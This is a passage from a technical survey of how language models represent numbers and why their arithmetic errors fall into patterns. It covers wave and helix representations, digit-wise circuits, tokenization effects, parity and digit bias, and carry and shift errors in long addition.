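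When Zhou and colleagues kept only the wave with a period of 520, the model's answers were normally distributed around the correct ones, and about 3.5 percent were exactly right. This is the closest their experiments come to a pure magnitude heuristic. A normal distribution centred on the correct answer with that success rate has a standard deviation of 11 or 12, and only about 7 percent of its wrong answers would have the correct units digit. When they kept only the wave with a period of 2, by contrast, the model got the parity right 99.6 percent of the time.

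A version of GPT-2-XL trained on addition without first learning from general text showed no such short waves. It got 94.4 percent of the sums right, and all its answers were within 2 of the correct total. This combination of high accuracy and small errors fits a single estimate with very little noise. The short waves seem to come from general training. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached only 54 percent accuracy, but 100 percent when it started with the number representations of a model already trained on text.

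Other models' errors look much more like those of the damaged network with weak long waves. Zhou and colleagues found that the share of errors that were multiples of 10 was 93 percent for GPT-J, a 2021 model, 73 percent for Phi-2, 87 percent for PaLM-2, and 100 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the models only estimated the answer, the share would be at most about 10 percent. The researchers could examine the internal waves only in the two open models, GPT-J and Phi-2, so the waves remain a hypothesis for the other three. Lost carries could also produce multiples of 10.

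### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) later studied whether models use such waves without being specially trained to add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They proposed that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. The representation of a number *a* combines *a* itself with cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T) for each period T, nine quantities in all.

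To add two numbers on a circle, one adds their angles. On the circle with a period of 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so a full turn brings 10 back to the position of 0. This is how 36 + 59 = 95 works:

| Period | Turn per unit | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What the sum's angle identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | An odd number |
| 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 0° | A multiple of 5 |
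| 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 180° | A number ending in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | A number ending in 95 |

The circles with short periods don't indicate a number's size. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes the same kind of parallel sums for 6 + 8, where the circle with a period of 10 gives 4, as it would for a total of 4, 14 or 24. The circle with a period of 100 distinguishes these totals but is more sensitive to noise. If every angle is off by 15 degrees, the units digit is still right, because neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, but the larger circle is off by about 4. The line must distinguish totals that are 100 apart, such as 34 and 134, because they have the same position on all four circles.

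Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the calculation in GPT-J as four steps:

1. The model represents each of the two numbers as a helix.
2. Attention modules, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both helices to the last token of the prompt.
3. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers gave it a different sum and then replaced the internal state for one number with a fitted helix for the original number. This raised the original answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the actual state and 3.1 for a fitted polynomial. They could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two helices in the third step. The account fits Llama3.1-8B less well than the other two models, and the researchers suggest that this model may use additional methods.

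They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 99, and the fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.997). But adding positions on that line gave the correct total for less than 20 percent of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80 percent right. Estimating size, even very accurately, is therefore a poor way to find an exact total.

Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent were 10 too low and 27.9 percent were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered whether lost carries could explain these errors. A carry from the units can be lost only if the units digits add up to 10 or more, which happens in 45 percent of random sums. If lost carries caused every answer that was 10 too low, all of those answers would come from such sums. In a chi-squared test, however, such sums were not significantly more common among these errors than among the others.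 This result doesn't rule out a few lost carries, but it makes them unlikely to be the main cause.

The scores for the possible answers suggested that most of GPT-J's near misses occur instead because the model fails to choose correctly between numbers with the right last digit. The strongest wave in the scores usually had a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct total also scored highly. The scores also tended to fall as the numbers got larger, which would explain why wrong answers were more often too low than too high.

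### Parallel paths in Claude

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses one path to approximate the sum and another to find its last digit. Both paths consist of features, which are patterns of internal activity that each respond to a particular property.

On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to one for sums near 92. On the other path, a feature that responds to a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, activating a feature for sums ending in 5.

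The researchers also changed the last-digit path directly. Claude was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. The relative error was only 0.15 percent, and it came entirely from the last digit.

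Suppose a model has one path that roughly estimates a sum and another that computes its last digit exactly, and it always answers with the number nearest the estimate that ends in that digit. It then gets the sum right whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 4, about 79 percent of the answers are right, compared with 10 percent for the estimates alone. Almost all the remaining answers are off by exactly 10. We would expect this combination to produce high accuracy with frequent misses of 10, a pattern that a single estimate can't produce.

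Range neurons, such as the one for results from 150 to 180 in the "bag of heuristics" account, could work similarly to the rough path. Evidence of a rough path in one model doesn't show that such a path causes another model's near misses.

### How common the wave patterns are

Wave-like number representations also occur in newer models than those in the 2024 work. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared embeddings, the lists of values with which a model first represents each token, across eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. All eight models had the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings, but they did not agree in this way for random word pieces. In six of the models, a probe built from waves usually read a number's value from the internal states of the middle layers with more than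 90 percent accuracy, even when the number appeared in ordinary text.

The patterns are also somewhat related to errors. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probe recovered the correct result more often on problems the model got right than on those it got wrong. In one test, however, a probe on at least one layer recovered the correct product for 26 percent of the failed multiplications. Because each layer had its own probe, some of these matches could be due to chance. The rest would mean that the model had the correct product at some stage but did not write it, much as Kantamneni and Tegmark suggested for GPT-J's sums.

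Štefánik and colleagues then pushed the internal states on failed problems towards the wave pattern for the correct answer. This corrected up to 30 percent of multiplication errors and 42 percent of division errors. The result shows that the pattern affects what the model writes, but not that a model could correct itself in this way, because the intervention required knowing the correct answer in advance.

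*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found an exception. The embeddings of OLMo 2 32B had little of the wave pattern, yet the model got only 0.05 percent of additions and 0.37 percent of subtractions wrong. Good arithmetic therefore doesn't require wave-like embeddings. The model's later layers might still contain waves, but in their later study Štefánik and colleagues left out models of more than 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits.

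Kadlčík and colleagues also checked whether errors involved numbers that their probe misread. Between 0 and 41 percent of errors did, depending on the model and the operation. These percentages should be compared with how often misread numbers would appear in the problems by chance. For Llama 3 1B, the misread numbers were 0, 4, 977 and 999. The addition problems used numbers from 1 to 499, so 4 was the only misread number that could be added. It would appear in about 0.4 percent of the problems, but 4.6 percent of the addition errors involved a misread number. In subtraction, where 4, 977 and 999 could all appear, misread numbers were in about 0.6 percent of the problems and 0.4 percent of the errors. Poor representations may therefore have contributed to the addition errors, but there is no sign that they contributed to the subtraction errors.

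They then adjusted the embeddings of those four numbers to fit the general pattern. The error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6 to 13.0 percent, and on multiplications from 8.5 to 7.7 percent. Most of the errors remained, so irregular embeddings can explain only some of them.

### Why a wrong digit can also be a near miss

Even if a model has a rough sense of size, a wrong answer's closeness to the correct one doesn't show that the model used that sense to produce it. If we number the places of an answer from the right, with the units as k = 0, the tens as k = 1 and so on, replacing the digit d with d′ in place k changes the answer by |d′ − d| × 10ᵏ. Two digits can differ by at most 9, so the change is at most 9 × 10ᵏ. A wrong units digit therefore changes the answer by at most 9, however the model produced it.

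For the sum 2,718 + 3,556 = 6,274, the table shows the largest error that one wrong digit in each place can cause if the answer still has four digits.

| Place | k | General limit, 9 × 10ᵏ | Most distant answer | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 0 | 9 | 6,279 | 5 | 0.08% |
| Tens | 1 | 90 | 6,204 | 70 | 1.1% |
| Hundreds | 2 | 900 | 6,974 | 700 | 11.2% |
| Thousands | 3 | 9,000 | 1,274 | 5,000 | 79.7% |

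Changing one digit of the correct answer 6,274 can produce 35 other four-digit numbers. Of these, 17 are within 1 percent of the correct answer: all nine with a different units digit and eight of the nine with a different tens digit. A fault that picked one of the 35 at random would therefore produce a near miss, by this definition, 49 percent of the time. Picking at random from all wrong four-digit answers would produce one only 1.4 percent of the time. A fault unrelated to size can thus make near misses 35 times as common as they would be if all wrong answers were equally likely.

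A low average error also does not prove that a model estimated its answers. Bolton and colleagues took a mean relative error of 1.1 percent in Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products as a sign that the general magnitude was correct, which is a fair description of the answers. But a model could produce errors this small without estimating. If it always got the 6 and the 2 in 6,274 right by working digit by digit and picked the other two digits at random, its wrong answers would have a mean relative error of only 0.5 percent.

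Carry errors can be just as small. If a model drops the carry from the units column in 2,718 + 3,556, it writes 6,264, which is 0.16 percent too low. Bie and colleagues found wrong carries in frontier models, and those that occur in a low column are near misses of this kind.

### When a near miss is evidence of estimation

Correct answers close to a round number can help distinguish these explanations. If the correct answer is 6,298, an estimate that is 3 too high gives 6,301, which differs in three digits. An error confined to the last two digits can't produce a number above 6,299. The table compares three simple methods using only their wrong answers.

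| | Estimate alone, off by up to 10 | First two digits correct, last two random | Estimate with exact last digit, off by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible wrong answers | 6,288 to 6,308 | 6,200 to 6,299 | 6,288 and 6,308 |
| Correct units digit | 10% | 9% | 100% |
| 6,300 or more | 45% | 0% | 50% |

The units digit alone can't distinguish an estimate from two random digits, because it is close to chance in both cases. Frequent answers on the far side of the round number favour an estimate. A digitwise algorithm can also cross the round number if an error in the units sets off a run of carries, so the researcher has to check whether one wrong carry would explain the answer.

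If the wrong answers cross round numbers but usually keep the correct last digit, the model must be using more than an estimate. Answers that are off by 10 should then also occur in sums with no carries. For example, combining a rough estimate of 770 with an exact last digit can produce 767 for 321 + 456 = 777, an error that a lost carry can't explain.

The near misses must also pass the shuffle test within a narrow range of correct answers. Only about a fifth of four-digit numbers lie within 10 of a multiple of 100, so a random set of problems contains fairly few correct answers close to a round number, and it is worth adding more. The added problems should have correct answers on both sides of the round number, so that a general tendency to guess high or low isn't mistaken for an effect of the boundary.

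## Errors in a single digit

If a model answers 934 to 478 + 356, its answer is a poor estimate because it is 100 more than the correct sum, 834, but two of its three digits are correct. Errors like this suggest that the model worked out the digits separately and got only one wrong. Recognising them requires both measuring the numerical difference and comparing the answers digit by digit. The table covers every three-digit answer that differs from 834 in exactly one digit.

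| Wrong digit | Possible answers | Signed error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 9, from 830 to 839 | −4 to +5 | 0.1% to 0.6% |
| Tens | 9, from 804 to 894 | −30 to +60 | 1.2% to 7.2% |
| Hundreds | 8, from 134 to 934 | −700 to +100 | 12.0% to 83.9% |

All 26 wrong answers differ from the correct one in a single digit (a digit distance of 1), but their absolute errors range from 1 to 700. If each of the 26 were equally likely, 65 percent of errors would be multiples of 10, and 31 percent would be multiples of 100. If all wrong three-digit answers were equally likely, those figures would be 9.9 and 0.9 percent. A chart of signed single-digit errors would therefore show spikes at multiples of 10 and 100, with little between them apart from a cluster near zero from errors in the units digit.

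Spikes in the error distribution at multiples of 10 are not enough to identify single-digit errors, because a miss by a multiple of 10 can change several digits. An answer of 806 instead of 796 is only 10 too high but has two wrong digits. It is best to count misses by multiples of 10 separately from single-digit substitutions, and to report the substitutions by column, because a wrong units digit could also come from an estimate.

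### Adding seven numbers

Levy and Geva looked for this pattern in Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for every number from 0 to 999. They gave it 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals between 0 and 1,000. The model writes each answer in one step, so a wrong digit it has already written can't cause an error in a later one.

Levy and Geva tested sums of four to eight numbers. Most of the wrong answers differed from the correct one by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, and about 80 percent were wrong in only one digit, often not the units digit. Wrong answers picked at random from numbers of the same length would differ from the correct one in a single digit 2.9 percent of the time for three-digit answers and 19.1 percent for two-digit ones. Guesses close to the correct answer could bring the rate closer to 80 percent, but most of those single-digit errors would be in the units digit.

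The figure is also close to what independent errors would produce. Suppose each digit of a three-digit answer has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If the model gets half of the sums right, as Llama 3 8B did with seven numbers, each digit must be wrong about 21 percent of the time, and 78 percent of the wrong answers would have exactly one wrong digit. If the errors were independent, the share would be higher for easier sums, such as 96 percent for a model that gets nine in ten right. But the share stayed near 80 percent even though sums of four numbers are presumably easier than sums of eight, so the digits probably don't fail entirely independently.

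GPT-4o's errors were also mostly multiples of 10. The study's main text gives the length of these sums as 20 numbers and its appendix gives 15, but the difference hardly affects the conclusion. Longer lists allow larger carries, and a miscounted carry usually changes just one digit. These errors therefore show that the models' mistakes line up with digit places, but not that the fault arose in the column with the wrong digit.

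### Comparing numbers that differ in one digit

In their other test, Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger, using all pairs from 0 to 999 that differ in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. The model was wrong for 6 percent of the pairs that differed in the units digit, 3 percent of those that differed in the tens and 8 percent of those that differed in the hundreds.

A model that compared rough sizes should distinguish 121 from 921 much more easily than 121 from 122. Llama 3 8B instead made the most mistakes when the numbers were furthest apart. Levy and Geva describe the errors as roughly equal across the three places, but the rate for hundreds was more than twice the rate for tens. That is stronger evidence against a comparison of sizes than equal rates would be. It is also the opposite of the ratio effect in *Learning to Learn a Language*, where accuracy fell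 as the numbers got closer together. Approximate size may therefore matter only in some models or tasks.

### Reading and changing the digits inside a model

Levy and Geva trained probes to read individual digits from the model's internal state, to find out whether it stores them separately. Each probe read one digit as a position on a circle, with digit *t* in base *b* at the point (cos(2π*t*/*b*), sin(2π*t*/*b*)), so neighboring digits in base 10 are 36 degrees apart. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200.

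In base 10, the probes recovered all the digits of a number 91 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Accuracy in other bases was usually 20 percent or lower, although it was higher in base 5. A probe that read the whole value from one circle with 2,000 positions was correct less than 1 percent of the time.

That last result is weaker than it looks because neighbouring numbers on such a circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so a probe could find the approximate value and still almost never identify the exact one. Bases such as 9 and 13 offer a fairer comparison, because their digits are 40 and 28 degrees apart, close to the spacing in base 10. The poor results in those bases are better evidence that the models store decimal digits in particular.

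The researchers then tested whether Llama 3 8B uses these circles. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds or subtracts 5. Moving the tens digit of 375 should produce 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer 15 percent of the time for hundreds and units and 10 percent for tens, and about half of its answers were close, for example with the changed digit off by one. A similar change along a straight line representing the number's value produced the intended answer less than 1 percent of the time.

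The digit circles therefore affect what the model writes, but most attempts to change a digit to the intended value failed. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other representations of the same number, or may pass on some of the information before the layer they changed. Their results do not rule out that the model also represents a number's approximate size alongside its digits.

*Modular Arithmetic* examines how models calculate the digits of an answer. The researchers studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all of which got at least 98.5 percent of the additions right. They searched the MLPs for neurons whose activity depended on the two digits in one column. For example, a neuron that responds the same way to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 may help calculate the units digit, because each of these sums has 7 + 1 in the units column.

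The groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds were largely distinct. In Llama 3 8B, an average of 60 percent of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the groups for addition. Subtraction used mostly different neurons.

To test what each group does, the researchers copied its activity from one sum into another. While Llama 3 8B was calculating 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of the units group with its activity during 261 + 512 = 773. The answer changed to 573, which has the hundreds and tens digits of 578 and the units digit of 773. The table shows how often such a swap produced exactly the intended answer in 200 pairs of additions.

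| Model | Units swapped | Tens swapped | Hundreds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The swaps often failed, especially in the largest model, but their effects mostly stayed in the intended column. When the researchers swapped the hundreds group in Llama 3 8B, the average probability of the intended answer rose from 0.2 to 45.8 percent. No other mixture of digits from the two answers gained more than about 5 percentage points. The effects were less contained for units, where the answer that took both its tens and units digits from the other sum gained almost 11 points.

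A fault in just one of these groups would produce a single-digit substitution. However, these experiments used sums that the models got right, so they show only how such an error could arise.

### Errors that start with the hundreds digit

Some models make errors that affect more than one digit. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on 319,972 sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. The model got 3,329 wrong, or about 1 percent.

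| Digit | Wrong answers in which it was wrong | Share of the 3,329 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 537 | 16% |
| Tens | 2,203 | 66% |
| Hundreds | 3,328 | almost 100% |

All but one of Gemma's wrong answers had a wrong hundreds digit, so at least 2,202 had both the hundreds and tens digits wrong. Single-digit errors therefore make up at most 34 percent of its errors, compared with about 80 percent for Llama 3 8B. Gemma makes so few mistakes that if its digits failed independently, more than 99 percent of its errors would be in a single digit.

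Gemma's errors still nearly always begin with the first digit. The model writes one digit per token, starting with the hundreds, and that digit was wrong in 3,328 of 3,329 cases. We would expect this if the model has to choose the hundreds digit before it has worked out the carries. A single lost carry can also change two digits. For 298 + 405 = 703, losing the carry from the units gives 693, which is 10 too low and has the wrong hundreds and tens digits. The counts are consistent with many errors of this kind, but Sun and colleagues do not give the sizes of the errors, so other explanations are also possible.

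They also don't describe how their program extracted the total from each reply or compared answers of different lengths. They showed the model two solved examples and asked it to repeat both numbers, followed by an equals sign and the total. If the model miscopied 327 as 427 and then added correctly, the program might have counted a wrong hundreds digit even though the addition was sound. Of the 320,400 possible sums of this kind, 428 are missing from the test without explanation. That is equal to 13 percent of the number of errors, so it would matter if the missing cases were replies that the program couldn't read.

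Sun and colleagues also found that the model's internal state often contains information about the correct hundreds digit when the model is about to write a different one. They trained probes on 800 sums, some of which the model got wrong. In the later layers, the best probes identified both the digit the model would write and the correct digit more than 90 percent of the time. Probes in the early layers could not, even though the digits of the numbers being added were already readable there. This suggests that the probes were not just doing the addition themselves. The researchers think the probes probably refined partial, noisy information, rather than reading a finished answer that the model failed to write.

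### Errors at token boundaries

An error can also recur at the same digit because of how the tokenizer splits the number. Singh and Strouse found the clearest example in an early version of GPT-3.5, which got the fourth digit wrong in 365 of the 400 sums whose answers had more digits than either number added.

In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the fourth digit is the 3 at the start of the answer's second token, 315. That 3 comes from the last column of the numbers' first tokens, 830 and 352, where 0 + 2 receives a carry, while the 1 and the 5 come from the first two columns of their second tokens, 208 and 945. The model therefore has to combine columns from two pairs of tokens to write 315. When the answer had as many digits as the longer number, its tokens lined up with that number's, and GPT-3.5 got 844 of 900 sums right.

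The token probabilities suggest that the model was close to guessing the fourth digit. Singh and Strouse measured entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly over the options. A completely random choice among ten tokens has an entropy of 2.30. The entropy for the second token of these answers was at least 2.07 when the model was wrong and 2.06 when it was right. The correct answer was among the five most probable tokens in about half of the errors, as it would be in a random ordering of ten.

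Singh and Strouse suggest that the model could produce the last two digits of the token but guessed the first, for example choosing among 015, 115 and so on up to 915. A random choice would be right 10 percent of the time, and the model was right 8.25 percent of the time. It sometimes got other digits of the token wrong too. So although the errors recurred in the same position, the model apparently had no reliable way of calculating that digit.

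GPT-3.5's other errors also depended on token boundaries. When commas grouped the digits into tokens from the right, it got 25 of 1,300 sums wrong, and in 24 of these one digit was off by one. Without commas, when the answer was no longer than the numbers added, 53 of 56 errors were of this kind. In 75 of these 77 off-by-one errors, the wrong digit was the last in its token. Only about a third of all digits are in that position, so this is very unlikely to be chance. A natural explanation is that the model got the carry from the next token wrong, because it had not yet written that token.

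On a chart of signed errors, these errors would also produce spikes three places apart, matching the token boundaries, rather than at every power of ten. When numbers are written with commas, an off-by-one error in the last digit of a token changes the answer by 1, 1,000 or 1,000,000. For example, a model that writes 11,832,536 instead of 11,831,536 is off by 1,000. Studies should therefore record a wrong digit's position in its token as well as its column.

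The first GPT-4 models, also from 2023, had the same weakness with longer answers, but it was milder. It was worse again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse assumed was a smaller model.

### Wrong digits with the right parity

A wrong digit can still contain some correct information. If a tens digit should be 4 and the model writes 8, the parity is still right. Bolton and colleagues tested for this in their 16,991 multiplications. The set contains every combination of one-digit and two-digit numbers, and random samples of 1,000 or 3,000 problems at each of four larger sizes, up to three digits by four.

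Their most accurate model was not the one with the strongest pattern.

| Model | Wrong tens digits with the correct parity | Products correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |

A wrong digit chosen at random has the correct parity 4/9 of the time, or 44.4 percent, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. If the correct digit is 4, for example, those four are 0, 2, 6 and 8. The Llama and Gemma models kept the parity at about this rate, but Qwen3.5-2B kept it in 92.7 percent of its 3,542 wrong tens digits.

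The 4/9 baseline assumes that a model writes all digits equally often. The baseline that Bolton and colleagues calculated from the model's own digits does not. Let *q*(*d*) be the share of the model's answers that have the digit *d* in a given column. If the correct digit is *y*, the expected rate of matching parity is

(sum of *q*(*d*) for every *d* ≠ *y* with the same parity as *y*) ÷ (sum of *q*(*d*) for every *d* ≠ *y*).

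They averaged this over all the errors in the column. If every digit has a share of 1/10, the average is 4/10 divided by 9/10, which is again 4/9, or about 44.4 percent. For Qwen3.5-2B, the average was between 44.3 and 44.5 percent in every column except the units, where it was 79.1 percent.

The units digit is different because a product is even unless both factors are odd. Among the problems where Qwen3.5-2B got the units digit wrong, 84.7 percent of the correct digits were even, and the model also wrote mostly even digits. If 18 percent of its answers ended in each even digit and 2 percent in each odd digit, a wrong units digit would be expected to match the parity of the correct one 72/82, or 88 percent, of the time when the correct digit is even, but only 8/98, or 8 percent, of the time when it is odd. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the average is 76 percent, close to the actual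 baseline.

This is why the model's 89.8 percent in the units column means much less than its 92.7 percent in the tens. It would have scored 84.7 percent in the units column if it had ended each of those wrong answers in some even digit, without knowing anything about the particular problem. The tens column had 12.7 matches for every mismatch, about 16 times the odds expected by chance, while the units column had 8.8, only 2.3 times the expected odds.

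The tens result also rules out carries that are wrong by one as the main cause of these errors. A digit that is off by one always has the wrong parity, so no more than 7.3 percent of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits can be off by one. The noisy-carry model that Wen and colleagues proposed for addition also failed to fit these multiplications. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, by contrast, 64 and 85 percent of the wrong digits were off by one, though these columns had far fewer errors.

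Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit, possibly using the repeating waves found in other models. A wave with a period of 2 would give only the parity of the whole product, which is the parity of its units digit. The tens digit is even when the product's remainder modulo 20 is from 0 to 9, and odd when it is from 10 to 19. To track the tens digit's parity, the model would need either a wave with a period of 20 or a separate representation of that digit.

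The parity of the tens digit may also be easier to learn than the digit itself. For 47 × 83 = 3,901, the remainders of the two numbers modulo 20 are 7 and 3. Their product is 21, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the tens digit must be even. Parity depends on 400 possible pairs of remainders, whereas the exact digit depends on the last two digits of both numbers, which can form 10,000 pairs. This explanation is only a possibility, because the researchers have not yet examined the model's internal states.

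It is not clear why the Llama and Gemma models lack the effect. Tokenization alone doesn't explain it, because Gemma also uses one token per digit, and separating the digits with spaces did not produce the effect in Llama. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these models may be too inaccurate to show it. But low accuracy alone did not remove the effect in Qwen3.5-2B, which got only 26.5 percent of its answers right when multiplying two three-digit numbers and still kept the parity in 91 percent of its wrong hundreds digits.

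### A preference for small digits

A model may also get a digit wrong because it writes some digits more often than others. If it is uncertain whether a digit should be 1 or 7, a general tendency to write 1 may determine which it writes. The position of the single wrong digit would then show where the model was uncertain, and its value would reflect that tendency.

Shao and colleagues give evidence from seven kinds of numerical problem that language models favor small digits. They found that this preference appears mainly in a model's last layers. When several digits were about equally likely at an intermediate layer, the probability of a 1 rose fastest in later layers. The overall preference for each digit across the MLP neurons had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit's frequency in a large collection of training text.

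The researchers then switched off the 0.01 percent of neurons that most strongly favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. In Mistral-7B's answers to problems about roots, the share of 1s fell from 21.6 to 10.7 percent. But accuracy hardly changed, with differences ranging from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.3 across four models and four kinds of problem.

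These net changes are small because new errors offset most of the corrections. For Qwen2.5-7B on linear equations, 5.05 percent of all problems changed from wrong to right, but accuracy rose by only 0.68 points, so about 4.4 percent must have changed from right to wrong. Shao and colleagues take the corrections as evidence that digit bias causes some errors, and their examples include answers with a stray 1. But almost any disturbance will change some uncertain answers, and switching off randomly chosen neurons would show how many. The researchers also say they have not established that the training text causes the bias.

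If a model has a digit bias, it will favour the same wrong digits whatever the correct digit is. We can test this by shuffling the wrong digits among errors in the same column. If the model's wrong digits are no more closely related to the correct ones than the shuffled digits are, bias is enough to explain them. A similar test, the baseline from the model's own digits, shows that a preference for even digits explains most of the matching parity in Qwen3.5-2B's units, but none of it in the tens.

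The sign of the errors is less useful, because lost carries and a preference for small digits both make answers too low more often than too high.

Digit bias is harder to test for in models with three-digit tokens, because they output whole groups of digits at once. Shao and colleagues left Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo out of their analysis of first wrong digits for this reason. Singh and Strouse instead tested whether GPT-3.5 favoured common tokens. They roughly estimated how common each token was from the order in which the tokenizer had created its tokens. When numbers were written without commas, the wrong token was more common than the correct one in 56 percent of 425 errors, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This is probably a real bias, but it is too weak to explain most of the errors.

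### Separate digits without an exact algorithm

A model could add the digits in each column without reliably carrying between columns. It might have learned, for each column, which digit results from each of the 100 possible pairs of digits. This would be enough to solve 347 + 231, which has no carries, and swapping the units part of the calculation would change only the units digit.

The main tests in *Modular Arithmetic* cannot rule out such a method, because they use only sums without carries. In about 70 percent of random sums of two three-digit numbers, the units or the tens produce a carry, so at least one digit of the answer depends on more than its own column. The researchers also tested sums with carries and concluded that the same mechanisms handle them. But showing that a model carries correctly requires changing the carry inside the network and checking that only the digits that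 depend on it change, as the study of small transformers did.

Single-digit errors alone don't show that a model uses a digitwise algorithm. GPT-3.5 could get seven digits of an eight-digit total right while almost guessing the other, and Qwen3.5-2B often got the parity of a tens digit right but the digit itself wrong. Both models treated digits separately, but neither had an exact method for the digit it got wrong. Evidence for a digitwise algorithm has to come from errors that depend on the carries in the particular problem.

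## Missed carries and shifted numbers in long addition

Someone adding two long numbers on paper can lose a carry or write one number a place too far to the left. *AI-rithmetic*, a February 2026 paper by Bie and colleagues at Google, tested language models for both mistakes. The team gave each model 10,000 sums of two numbers, covering every length from 1 to 100 digits. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

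Accuracy fell well below 100 percent for every model except the one with code, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Some models did better at one length than at a slightly shorter one.

### Recognising a wrong carry

To find wrong carries, Bie and colleagues' program compares the model's answer with the correct one from left to right until it reaches the first wrong digit. It then looks at the column immediately to the right, which supplies the carry. The answer counts as a close-carry error in two cases:

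- the digit is 1 too high and the column to its right has a sum of 9, so it just fails to carry
- the digit is 1 too low and the column to its right has a sum of 10, so it only just carries

The column sums are the correct ones, including any incoming carry. If the two answers have different lengths, the program first adds zeros to the front of the shorter one.

| Sum | Wrong answer | First wrong digit | Column sum to its right | Close-carry error? |
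|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 302 | Hundreds, 1 too low | 10 | Yes |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 498 | Hundreds, 1 too high | 9 | Yes |
| 478 + 356 = 834 | 824 | Tens, 1 too low | 14 | No |
| 478 + 356 = 834 | 934 | Hundreds, 1 too high | 13 | No |

The answer 824 is missing a carry, but the rule excludes it because 14 is well above 10. This strictness keeps accidental matches rare. In a random sum of two long numbers, slightly under 10 percent of columns sum to 9, and about as many sum to 10. About 2 percent of wrong answers would pass the test if the first wrong digit were random, and about 10 percent would pass if that digit were always off by one but unrelated to the next column.

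The two combinations in the rule were much more common than any other pairing of digit error and column sum. Off-by-one digits therefore occurred mainly where changing the next column's sum by one would change the carry.

### Recognising a shifted number

To test for misalignment, the program shifts one of the two numbers by 1 to 10 places relative to the other, in either direction, and computes the 20 incorrect sums that result. For example, 555555 + 123456 = 679011, but moving the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Any answer that starts with 567900 therefore counts as misaligned.

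Only the first six digits have to match, because a model that has shifted a number often makes further mistakes later in the answer. The rule also excludes answers that repeat one of the two numbers. The rule can't detect shifts in short sums. For example, shifting 478 one place to the left turns 478 + 356 into 4780 + 356, which gives 5136, but that answer has only four digits.

Bie and colleagues estimate that a random answer would pass this test about 0.002 percent of the time, since at most 20 of roughly a million possible six-digit beginnings match. Wrong answers aren't random, though, and a model could also pass by copying the first six digits of one of the numbers and getting the rest wrong. Such copying can't explain most of the matches. It would usually match a shift of seven or more places, where the other number no longer overlaps those six digits, but the most common shifts were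 one or three places in the models with a clear preference.

### How many errors the two rules explain

The two rules together account for more than half of every model's errors.

| Model | Errors explained | Digits per token | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | 3 | Mixed directions |
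| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

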